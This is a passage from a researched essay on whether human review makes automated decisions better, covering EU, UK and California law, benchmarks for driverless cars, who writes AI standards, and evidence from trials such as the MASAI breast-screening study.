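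### How a nominal human changes the applicant's rights

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

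If a bank's employee confirms every refusal, the bank can argue that the decision was not solely automated and that Article 22 doesn't apply. If that argument succeeds, the loan applicant loses her rights under that article, including the right to have someone at the bank hear her objection. A nominal reviewer may therefore leave her worse off than no reviewer, because the employee confirms the refusal before she has a chance to object.

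European guidance that Green quotes says human involvement must be more than "a token gesture", and the UK's data protection regulator says Article 22 still covers a decision that an employee merely rubber-stamps. But enforcing this requires someone to find out what the employee did before signing.

The Court of Justice of the European Union closed part of this gap in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency withheld the details as a trade secret and said its customers made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Otherwise the agency could avoid explaining the score by saying it had made no decision, and the bank couldn't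 explain it because it hadn't calculated it.

After *SCHUFA*, a credit agency can be subject to the rules on automated decisions even if a bank employee signs off on the loan decision. But this depends on how the bank uses the score. The German court that referred the case had said that a low score almost always led to refusal. The ruling might not apply to a lender whose staff really weighed the score against other information, and an applicant would struggle to prove that the staff hadn't done so.

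The UK adopted a stricter definition in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act does not say how much involvement is meaningful, but it lets a minister make regulations about which cases count as having meaningful involvement.

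The same Act also reduces the legal consequences of the label. Unless a decision uses sensitive data, such as health records, a UK organisation no longer needs one of the old exceptions to automate it. It must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A bank therefore has less reason to hire someone to approve decisions as a formality, since it can automate openly and keep its staff for people who object. This may help applicants who complain, but the bank no longer has to justify automating the decision.

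### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 avoids the problem of nominal human review in another way. Article 14, its rule on human oversight, applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including programs that score people's creditworthiness. The rule still covers such a program when an employee makes the final decision.

The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, watch for malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. She must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can do these things. The deployer, the organisation using it, must assign the work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

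This division is sensible, because a bank can train its employee but can't add a missing stop button to someone else's software. But a person who can override an output may not recognise when to do so. Slosser and colleagues asked when a system counts as understandable under the proposed Act and when a person should override it, and the adopted text doesn't answer either question. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest requirement, given that the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment followed a discriminatory AI even after a warning. Technical standards could make these duties more exact, for example by requiring tests of how many planted errors overseers catch.

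Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of two officers caught 90 percent of the errors in Detroit's matches, and their mistakes were independent, about 1 in 100 wrong matches would get through, compared with 10 in 100 with one officer. But the officers would probably make some of the same mistakes, since they would be comparing the same two faces. The Act also allows EU or national law to exempt the police from the two-person rule on the grounds that it is disproportionate, so the rule may not apply in the cases where a mistake leads to an arrest.

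These duties do not yet bind most high-risk systems. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly beforehand. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

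### California's law on firing people

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on the use of automated systems to discipline or fire employees. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). In a press release, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), Sen. Jerry McNerney's office had described the bill as the first of its kind in the United States.

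An employer may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If it relies *primarily* on one, it must have a person corroborate the decision. If she can't corroborate it, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. This requirement is more specific than "meaningful involvement" because it gives the reviewer a task and sets a consequence if she cannot complete it.

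But the reviewer may corroborate the program's output with the same data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse's program recommends firing a worker because his scanner recorded two idle hours a day, and the scanner was broken. A reviewer who looks at the scanner's records will find the two idle hours and confirm the decision. If she asks his supervisor, she may learn that the scanner was broken. The law mentions supervisors' evaluations, personnel files and witness interviews as possible evidence, but doesn't require her to use any of them.

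An employer that relied primarily on the system must tell the employee so in a separate written notice. It must also name a person to contact and, if asked, describe the employee's data that the system used. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out that the law does not define "primarily relies", so an employer may be tempted to claim that the output was only one factor among several. The law makes this harder by shifting the burden of proof once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system to make the decision. The employer must then prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

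The penalty is only $500 per violation, although public officials can also seek court orders and damages. Earlier drafts would have let workers sue for damages themselves and obtain a copy of their data from the last 12 months (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026), but the legislature removed both provisions.

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. He objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used "even the most innocuous tools", Elletson (2025) reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*. The narrower law avoids burdening companies that use software to arrange shifts, but it also leaves out job applicants whom a program rejects without human review.

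### Assumptions that regulators now question

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has become sceptical of human review that is mainly a formality. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists assumptions that it considers wrong. One is that reviewers who are formally allowed to change a decision can do so in practice. The paper illustrates this with Poland's employment service, which used a program between 2014 and 2019 to sort jobseekers into three categories that received different amounts of help. Advisers could change the category, but they had too many clients and little guidance on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

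Laws that require human review also assume that reviewers will want to protect the people affected. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and demanded repayment of supposed debts. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but many processed them without a proper review because targets rewarded them for issuing more. These employees had the power to stop a wrong notice. A law that gave them more authority or a clearer explanation of the program would not have changed what their managers wanted from them.

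The EDPS also rejects the assumption that oversight can make up for a system's shortcomings. It discusses IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. The system's providers had relied on doctors to notice these errors, but many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge the recommendations.

The EDPS chose these cases because oversight failed in them, so we can't use them to estimate how often it fails. They show that it can fail for reasons that have little to do with the reviewer's skill. Article 14 requires reviewers to have competence, training and authority, which would address some of the Polish advisers' difficulties, but a manager's hostility to overrides may never appear in any document a regulator sees.

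When people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS proposes a "presumption of automation by default", under which the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone and plan its safeguards accordingly. The EDPS says it is not interpreting the law, so the proposal isn't binding. But if courts applied a similar presumption to Article 22, the bank would have to show that its employee did more than sign. If it couldn't, the applicant would keep her right to contest the refusal.

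### Rights that do not depend on the catch rate

A defender of these laws could accept nearly all of this criticism and still want to keep them, because some of the protection they offer doesn't depend on the first reviewer catching mistakes. The GDPR lets people contest certain decisions. California's law requires employers to tell fired workers that a program was behind their dismissal, without which they could hardly argue that it made a mistake, and whom to ask about it.

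Contesting a decision can also bring in new information, such as the loan applicant's hospital stay. But the overall effect may be small. If a program wrongly refuses 100 people and 10 of them object, a reviewer who corrects 8 of those refusals has corrected 80 percent of the errors she sees but only 8 percent of all the errors. The 90 who don't object may include those with the least time, money or confidence to complain.

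Required review may also protect people by delaying a decision, if the review happens before the decision takes effect. If someone must check a fraud finding before the state takes money from a person's wages, even a slow review gives that person time to respond. California's rule works this way because it requires corroboration before a firing. Under the GDPR, people usually exercise the right to human intervention after the decision, so delay only makes a rejected loan applicant wait longer.

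The named contact's usefulness depends on what that person can do. California's law requires a contact who can provide more information, but that person need not have the power to reverse the decision, and the employer need not reconsider it. A fired worker who reaches someone without that power may at least learn enough to complain to the state's Labor Commissioner.

These are good reasons to keep rights to notice, explanation and challenge, and letting people be heard also respects their dignity. But most people wronged by a program will never use those rights, so the rights don't justify letting a government use a program it would otherwise consider too inaccurate.

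### Green's alternative

Green wants governments to stop treating the presence of human reviewers as sufficient, but he doesn't propose simply removing them. He wants governments to adopt institutional oversight, which would work in two stages.

In the first stage, an agency must justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all. It must rule out uses that are unacceptable however accurate the algorithm is, then consider how much discretion the decision needs and whether rigorous, transparent tests support the algorithm. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has done well in the tests, the agency may rely mainly on it. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the algorithm may help them only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

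The agency must also test any planned human review. Green suggests starting with quick, cheap laboratory experiments on ordinary people, then testing the professionals who would use the algorithm, and monitoring them once it is in use. Monitoring matters because some faults appear only in practice, such as the database fault in Allegheny County, which a laboratory test with correct records would not have revealed.

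In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Green's model for cities is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could use their existing procedure for publishing proposed regulations and responding to comments.

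Under the AI Act, before public bodies and lenders first use certain high-risk systems, they must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights, describe their arrangements for human oversight and notify a regulator. But they don't have to show that the overseers catch errors, and they don't need anyone's approval to use the systems.

An obvious objection to Green's proposal is its cost. If a program errs in 1 percent of cases, an agency would need reviewers to check 10,000 cases to see how they handle 100 natural errors. At six minutes per case, that would take 1,000 hours. The agency could instead use 200 cases, 100 of them with planted errors, and finish in 20 hours. But people catch more errors when errors are common, so the shorter test would probably overstate how well reviewers do in practice. A small town can't easily afford the longer test, but several towns that buy the same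 program could share one if their reviewers have similar information and workloads.

Delaying a program for experiments and hearings also harms people if the program would make fewer mistakes than the officials it replaces, because the officials keep making those mistakes in the meantime. Public approval may also lead to the wrong decision, as community pressure arguably did over Flint's water pipes. Institutions can rubber-stamp decisions too. The EDPS describes how England's exam regulator used an algorithm in 2020 that gave about 40 percent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

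These objections are a reason to match the procedure to the stakes. Green allows for this by limiting it to high-stakes uses, though he doesn't say exactly where the threshold should be. An agency could also begin with a trial in which officials decide as before and the program's recommendations affect nobody. Comparing the recommendations with the officials' decisions would show where the program errs, and the agency could then give other officials a sample of the recommendations to see which errors they catch. If the program turned out to be much better than the officials, the trial would have delayed an improvement by some months. In Michigan, such a trial could have revealed that most of the fraud findings were wrong before the state took anyone's wages.

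## Must people set the standards that automated systems have to meet?

Michigan could have run a trial to measure how often MIDAS was wrong, but the state would still have had to decide how many wrong fraud findings to accept. Setting that limit is different from reviewing a case. The bank employee who reviews a refusal checks whether the program got one applicant right, while whoever sets the bank's standard decides how many applicants the program may get wrong and whether refusing a reliable borrower is worse than lending to an unreliable one.

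### What crash data leave open

Suppose a city has 100 road deaths a year, 70 of them people in vehicles and 30 pedestrians. Engineers predict that if a new driverless car replaced human drivers, 30 people in vehicles and 40 pedestrians would die each year. (These numbers are invented.) Total deaths would fall by 30, but 10 more pedestrians would die each year. Better data could make the prediction more exact, but it could not settle whether the city should allow the car.

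Someone who counts every death equally would allow a self-driving car that saves 40 people in vehicles but leads to 10 more pedestrian deaths. Someone who thinks a new technology shouldn't make any group less safe would reject it. A third person might give pedestrians' deaths extra weight because pedestrians didn't choose to ride in the car and get little benefit from it. She would reject the car only if she gave a pedestrian's death more than four times the weight of a passenger's, and no amount of test driving can determine the right weight.

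The city could also wait for a better car. If engineers need two years to bring pedestrian deaths back down to 30, waiting would save 20 pedestrians, but 80 more people in vehicles would die. On the other hand, a manufacturer that can already sell its car has less reason to improve it quickly. The city could investigate how much less, but whether saving the 20 justifies losing the 80 is a value judgment.

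A computer could answer that too. A language model will give a weight if asked, and a program could infer one from surveys or from what people pay for safer cars. But somebody would have to decide whose preferences count and whether they are a good guide, so people would still be making the value judgment, only less visibly. The pedestrians would also have nobody to argue with. If those who hold power over others owe them a justification they could accept, as Binns argues, the people who bear the risk should have some say in how much is acceptable.

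### How good a driver must a car be?

At least four benchmarks for self-driving cars have supporters. To compare them, suppose, again with invented numbers, that average human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance and that careful and competent drivers have 60.

| Benchmark | A car it would allow | A car it would keep off the road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The average driver | One with 80 crashes | One with 110 crashes |
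| A careful and competent driver | One with 55 crashes | One with 80 crashes |
| Fewer harms overall | One with 110 crashes, if it mostly replaces drunk drivers | One with 80 crashes, if cheap rides double the distance people travel |
| Compliance with every traffic rule | One that never breaks a rule but brakes so abruptly that other cars hit it | One that crosses a solid line to get around a broken-down lorry |

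The average driver is a lower standard than it may seem, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo's published comparison is with average drivers, and its advantage would be smaller against careful ones. If careful drivers had half as many airbag crashes as average drivers, Waymo's 82 percent reduction in those crashes would become 64 percent.

Counting harms overall measures what matters most to public health, but it makes approval depend on things the manufacturer doesn't control, such as who gives up driving. It would also allow the car that kills more pedestrians. A requirement to obey every traffic rule is easy to state and would have kept Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. But almost no human driver meets it, and many violations do no harm. One of Koopman's readers guesses that nearly everyone commits at least ten violations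 a day. A regulator could sensibly insist on perfect compliance with a few rules, such as those about school buses, and tolerate occasional breaches of others.

### The British and United Nations rules

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the standard of a careful and competent driver, which is already the legal benchmark for human drivers, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. The Act also adopts a version of the third benchmark, since it requires road safety in Great Britain to be better with authorised vehicles than it would be without them. A vehicle can drive "legally" under the Act without complying perfectly with traffic law, as long as its risk of committing an infraction is acceptably low, so someone has to decide what is acceptable.

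The Act requires the transport secretary to publish a statement of safety principles, which will guide decisions about which vehicles to authorise. The government published a draft in June 2026 in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), which also describes how hard it was to agree on a benchmark. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had asked the public about three: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and something safer than the average driver overall. All respondents wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. When an earlier government proposed "competent and careful", 56 percent of respondents were in favour and 39 percent against.

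The Act would allow a higher standard, but the draft requires only that vehicles be equivalent to careful and competent drivers. The government argues that nobody has defined a higher standard in a measurable way, and that demanding one would delay the safety benefits. Delay would lose those benefits only if cars meeting the lower standard would save lives as soon as they arrived. They probably would if they matched careful drivers and mostly replaced average ones, but the regulator has to establish that they match careful drivers before it can estimate how many lives a delay would lose.

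Some people asked for a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The government declined because the first fleets will be too small for anyone to tell whether they meet such a target. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose careful drivers have one fatal crash every 200 million miles. To be 95 percent confident that a driverless car is no worse, a regulator would need to see about 600 million miles without a fatal crash. A trial fleet of 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take 120 years to drive that far.

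The draft instead sets out ten principles, most of them about behaviour that examiners can test, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic law and adapting to the weather. A Dutch regulator similarly defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The British government thinks vehicles that behave like careful drivers will make the roads safer. This is plausible, but examiners can test only the situations they think of, and a car that drives well in a hundred of them may still respond wrongly to a school bus. The Act therefore also requires the transport secretary to report every year on how authorised vehicles perform.

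The consultation document is stricter about the pedestrian problem than the principle it proposes. The document says that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety, which would rule out the invented car. But the principle is to avoid "any *disproportionate* increase in risk to any group". A manufacturer could argue that 10 more pedestrian deaths are proportionate to 40 fewer deaths in vehicles, and the wording doesn't settle whether that would be right. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the final statement to reach Parliament in 2027.

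The international rules use almost the same benchmark. On 24 June 2026, a vehicle forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One set, a UN Regulation for approving vehicles, requires an automated driving system to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". The British government expected this regulation to come into force in early 2027. The other set, a Global Technical Regulation, takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In the United States, NHTSA plans to ask for public comment on how to test automated driving systems.

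Under the Global Technical Regulation, manufacturers must test their systems in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and keep monitoring the vehicles after selling them. They must also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system can do the whole job of driving (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). It makes sense for the manufacturer to write this argument, since it knows the car best, but the rule protects people only if the officials who read the argument can find its weak points.

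### Who writes the standards behind the AI Act?

British residents could at least comment on what "careful and competent" should mean. Under the EU's AI Act, much of the equivalent work happens in technical committees that few people have heard of. For instance, the Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to turn such requirements into technical standards.

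National standards bodies nominate the experts who write the drafts, and many of these experts work for technology companies or consultancies. The national bodies then comment and vote on each draft. If the Commission accepts the finished standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. If a company follows the standard, its system is then legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. A company may comply in another way, but it would have to prove that its method is good enough, so most will probably follow the standard. Work on the standards has taken longer than planned, which was one reason the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

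Critics object that the people affected by these systems are scarcely represented. Organisations for consumers and workers can take part and comment but do not vote at the European level. Few can pay someone to attend technical meetings for years, and a loan applicant is unlikely to attend at all. This matters more because the committees do not deal only with technical questions such as file formats. A committee writing a standard on how to measure a credit program's accuracy has to decide whether to report errors separately for different groups, and whether wrongful refusals count as much as unpaid loans. Engineers may know how to measure both kinds of error, but this gives them no special authority on how to weigh them.

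One good reason to have engineers write technical standards is that a committee of loan applicants might demand a test that nobody can carry out. The Commission could keep the experts and still require them to list the value judgments in each draft, so that elected politicians or a panel of affected people could decide those points separately. Carmakers also have a voice at the UNECE forum, where their international organisation welcomed the draft rules on automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. But governments cast the votes there, and voters can hold them responsible for the result.

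### Letting a language model draft the rules

People can also hand over part of the standard-setting to AI. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's language model Gemini to write federal regulations. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals. The report relied on department records and interviews with six employees, one of whom said the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule.

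The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that getting a draft out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to notes of the meeting. Ascher (2026) points out in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* that legal and policy experts usually draft rules, often over a long period.

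The department did not respond to ProPublica's request for comment, so the account of human review comes from employees who attended a demonstration in December 2025. They remembered the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work and staff could do the rest. One concluded that their job would be to "proofread this machine product". A July 2026 policy from the US Department of Transportation (2026) bases the amount of oversight an AI system needs on how often and how persistently people use it, and on its impact. By that principle, a draft pipeline rule should get close oversight, but the principle doesn't establish who would check the draft or how.

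Proofreading would turn the people who set standards into reviewers of a machine's output, with the same risk of automation bias as any other reviewer. Some errors would be easy to find. At the demonstration, Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule but, as one employee recalled, seemed to lack the text that would become law. A proofreader may find it harder to notice a missing alternative. If the draft requires pipeline inspections every five years, she can check that the sentence is clear and the citations are real without asking why the interval isn't three years. Somebody who writes the rule has to choose a number, and is more likely to consider what each choice would cost and whom it would endanger.

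The department also has fewer people to do the checking. Since President Trump returned to office, it had lost a net total of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers. A mistake in a rule affects far more people than a mistake in one loan decision.

Still, human officials also make mistakes in drafts, and when a rule would prevent accidents, delaying it harms people. Researchers who follow the government's use of AI told ProPublica that a model could save time as a research assistant if people supervised it closely. Federal agencies also normally have to publish a proposed rule, consider the public's comments and explain their decision, and courts can strike down a rule that the agency cannot justify. These steps might catch mistakes that a proofreader missed. But agencies are also developing AI tools to sort and categorise public comments, according to *Some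 First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). If a model drafts the rule, groups the objections and drafts the replies, an official could approve a standard without considering the strongest objection to it.

### When the law prefers the machine

Courts set standards too. In a malpractice case, a court asks whether the doctor met the standard of care, roughly the care a competent doctor would have provided. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) argues that this standard could push doctors out of diagnosis without anyone deciding that it should.

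Their argument starts from a machine that is demonstrably better than doctors at diagnosing some disease. A hospital that doesn't use it will fall below the standard of care and lose lawsuits when its doctors get a diagnosis wrong. Once hospitals use the machine, a doctor who overrides it takes a serious legal risk. Suppose she disagrees with it about ten patients and is right about seven of them. Her patients as a group are better off if she follows her own judgment, but the other three can sue her and show that the machine was right. If she follows the machine every time, she can defend herself with its record, so the law would give her a reason to rubber-stamp its diagnoses.

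Hospitals would then need fewer diagnosticians, and fewer young doctors would train in the specialty. Froomkin and colleagues worry most about the patient records that machines learn from, because more and more of them would contain diagnoses made by machines. If a machine consistently mistook one disease for another and doctors treated patients accordingly, the records might never contain the data needed to correct the error, and there might be nobody left with the skill to notice it.

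They propose changing the standard of care to require meaningful participation by a physician. They acknowledge that this would be expensive, because the hospital would pay for both the machine and the doctor. They also recognise that a doctor may overrule correct diagnoses, and that if the machine is good enough, her participation will make patients' results worse on average. Today's patients would then have to accept some wrong diagnoses so that future patients have people who can check the machines. That may be a fair exchange, but it is a value judgment, like the city's decision about pedestrians, and patients should know that someone is making it for them.

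Hospitals might preserve the skills at a lower cost. Froomkin and colleagues mention a corps of medical researchers who would audit the machines. Doctors could also diagnose a sample of patients independently, so that some records don't depend on the machine. Their argument is also a prediction about courts, and it depends on the machine being better in practice. A language model that beats doctors on written cases might not beat them with patients who forget to mention a symptom.

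### Does a good standard make a system safer?

A sceptic can accept that people should set standards and still doubt that this makes automated decisions more reliable. If a panel of pedestrians, passengers and engineers agrees on an acceptable crash rate, the agreement itself does not change how often automated cars crash. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, makes a related point in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*. It welcomed the UN rules but called them the beginning of a regulatory framework "rather than the definitive validation" of the technology.

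What happened with school buses in Austin supports the sceptic. Texas lawmakers had set a legitimate and unusually clear standard, and Waymo's cars broke it repeatedly, even after a recall. Koopman thinks a human driver with dozens of such violations would probably have lost her licence, whereas the state did nothing noticeable to Waymo. He suggests giving automated vehicles something like the penalty points that human drivers get, so that repeated violations would force a company to stop operating, at least in the conditions where its cars had failed. He also wants federal tests of how the cars behave at school buses, red lights, stop signs, and pedestrian and railway crossings. He accepts that passing would not prove a car safe, but the tests would keep clearly incapable cars off the road and give regulators a firmer basis for recalls.

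Testing and enforcement achieve what the sceptic says a standard cannot, but they also need a standard. Under a points system, someone has to decide how many points a car gets for passing a school bus, how many for rolling through an empty junction, and how many a company may collect before it has to stop. If it has to stop, people who would have taken its taxis may drive themselves, and some of them will crash. So regulators cannot settle the value judgments once and leave the rest to technicians. They also cannot substitute wide consultation for tests, because a country that adopted the average driver as its benchmark and promptly suspended every fleet that fell short might well have safer roads than one that chose the careful and competent driver and never checked whether fleets met that standard.

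## What conditions let a human reviewer improve decisions?

A country that tests driverless cars against a standard could also test human reviewers, but it would first have to know what a reviewer needs. Sterz and colleagues, who assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, propose four conditions in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. To prevent a harm, a person must have an action that would prevent it, know when to take it, be able to carry it out, and want to do so. The table lists these conditions as questions about the bank employee who reviews refusals.

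| Condition | Question about the employee | Example of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal power | If she reverses a refusal, does the applicant get the loan? | Her manager routinely restores the program's decision. |
| Access to the relevant facts | Can she see the file, and does she know where the program tends to go wrong? | She sees only the score. |
| Self-control | Can she still concentrate on the last file of the day? | She has read 90 files and can't take in another. |
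| Fitting intentions | Does she want to find wrong refusals? | Her bonus depends on how many files she closes. |

Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to influence a system, such as pressing a broken stop button. People apparently notice when they have no real choice. In an experiment about a drone crash, described in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These results describe how overseers felt rather than how well they performed, but a reviewer who thinks her decisions have no effect has little reason to study the case.

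Access to the facts includes knowing how the machine fails. Sterz and colleagues recommend training people on cases the system got wrong. Crootof and colleagues give the example of the 737 Max. Boeing did not require simulator training for it until tests showed that even expert pilots used the wrong procedures in emergencies involving the plane's automated flight-control software.

A reviewer's self-control depends on the job as well as on character. If watching a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, Sterz and colleagues would call the oversight ineffective.

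A reviewer can also have unsuitable intentions without meaning any harm. Crootof and colleagues describe American doctors who must consult an algorithm before prescribing opioids. The company behind it insists that it does not replace the doctor's judgment, but a doctor who overrules a high risk score may face prosecution for overprescribing. A bank could create a milder conflict by requiring reviewers to write a report when they override a decision but not when they confirm one.

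According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who meets the first three conditions is also morally responsible for the outcome. So before a bank can blame an employee for a wrong refusal, it must give her most of what she needs to prevent it.

The conditions are more useful for ruling out a bad arrangement than for proving that a good one works. Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify how much power or knowledge is enough, because that depends on the context. An employee who sees only a score plainly knows too little, but one who sees the whole file might catch 20 percent or 80 percent of the errors.

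### Workload, screens and training

Gaube and colleagues ask whether the reviewer has the right information, whether she notices it, and whether she interprets it correctly. Suppose a bank's program used the wrong income figure. If the payslip isn't in the file, the bank has to obtain it. If the payslip is on page nine and reviewers don't read that far, the screen should show the payslip's figure beside the one the program used. If the reviewer sees both figures and assumes there is a good reason for the difference, she needs training.

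Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers. They found a risk that each overseer would leave problems to the other, which clearer roles might have prevented.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check them all anyway and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the kinds of mistakes the AI tended to make, concentrating on borderline grades, or choosing tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade.

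The first two strategies could help reviewers find more errors per hour, but there is no obvious reason why enjoyable tests would contain more errors. The participants also wanted a clear job description, some insight into how the AI graded, a meaningful role, and contact with other reviewers. Faas and colleagues drew twelve considerations for designing a reviewer's screen from these wishes. They worked with only four small groups and studied how the task felt, so a bank that followed their advice would still need to test whether its employees caught more errors.

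Organisations can limit fatigue by rotating reviewers and teaching them to recognise when they are tired, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends.

### A second reader where it matters most

The Swedish breast-screening trial MASAI randomly assigned women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening in which AI determined how many radiologists read each one. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The radiologists also received decision support from the software, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

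Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the results of the completed trial in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The figures below come from *Augmentation or erosion?*, which also covers the trial's earlier analyses. The full trial included 105,934 women.

| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
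| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. If workload means the number of readings, about one mammogram in nine must have had a second reader.

Gommers and colleagues define interval cancers as those that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They matter because a method could find more cancers at screening and still miss dangerous ones. The interval cancer rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so chance could explain the difference. The researchers could conclude only that the AI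 method was not worse by more than the margin they had set.

Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm. An expert panel thinks this is not the main explanation for the increase, because most were small and invasive but had not spread to the lymph nodes (*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*). The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so the effect on either is unknown.

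In MASAI, a radiologist examined every mammogram, and the software assigned a second radiologist to those where another look was most likely to find something. A bank that makes an employee sign every refusal, by contrast, uses a little of her time on each, however likely it is to be wrong. *Performance across different versions* reports that, in a later retrospective study, the version used in MASAI gave 87 percent of the cancers found at screening a score of 10. If it did equally well in Sweden, roughly one woman in 20 in the double-read group had a cancer that screening found, compared with one in 160 overall. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so this selection may have made the radiologists' work easier as well as shorter.

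A weakness of the arrangement is that only one radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, among which cancer was even rarer than usual. In the same retrospective study, the software gave a score of 10 to only 45 percent of interval cancers, so under MASAI's rules most of the women with these cancers would have had a single reader.

The trial is good evidence for the whole arrangement, which found more cancers with far less work, but not for any one part of it. The radiologists in the AI group also had decision support, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from reassigning the second reader. No group was screened by software alone.

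A bank could try something similar by having one officer assess each application properly and a second officer review those where a mistake is most likely or would do the most harm. Collecting fewer signatures could free up time for this.

### Doctors who got used to AI

The first reader in MASAI is useful partly because she can find a cancer that the software scored too low. She may become worse at this if she gets used to the software's help, one of the ironies of automation that Bainbridge described.

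The most prominent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can help doctors find adenomas while it is switched on. In one randomised trial of 685 patients, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors found an adenoma in 54.8 percent of colonoscopies with AI, compared with 40.4 percent without it.

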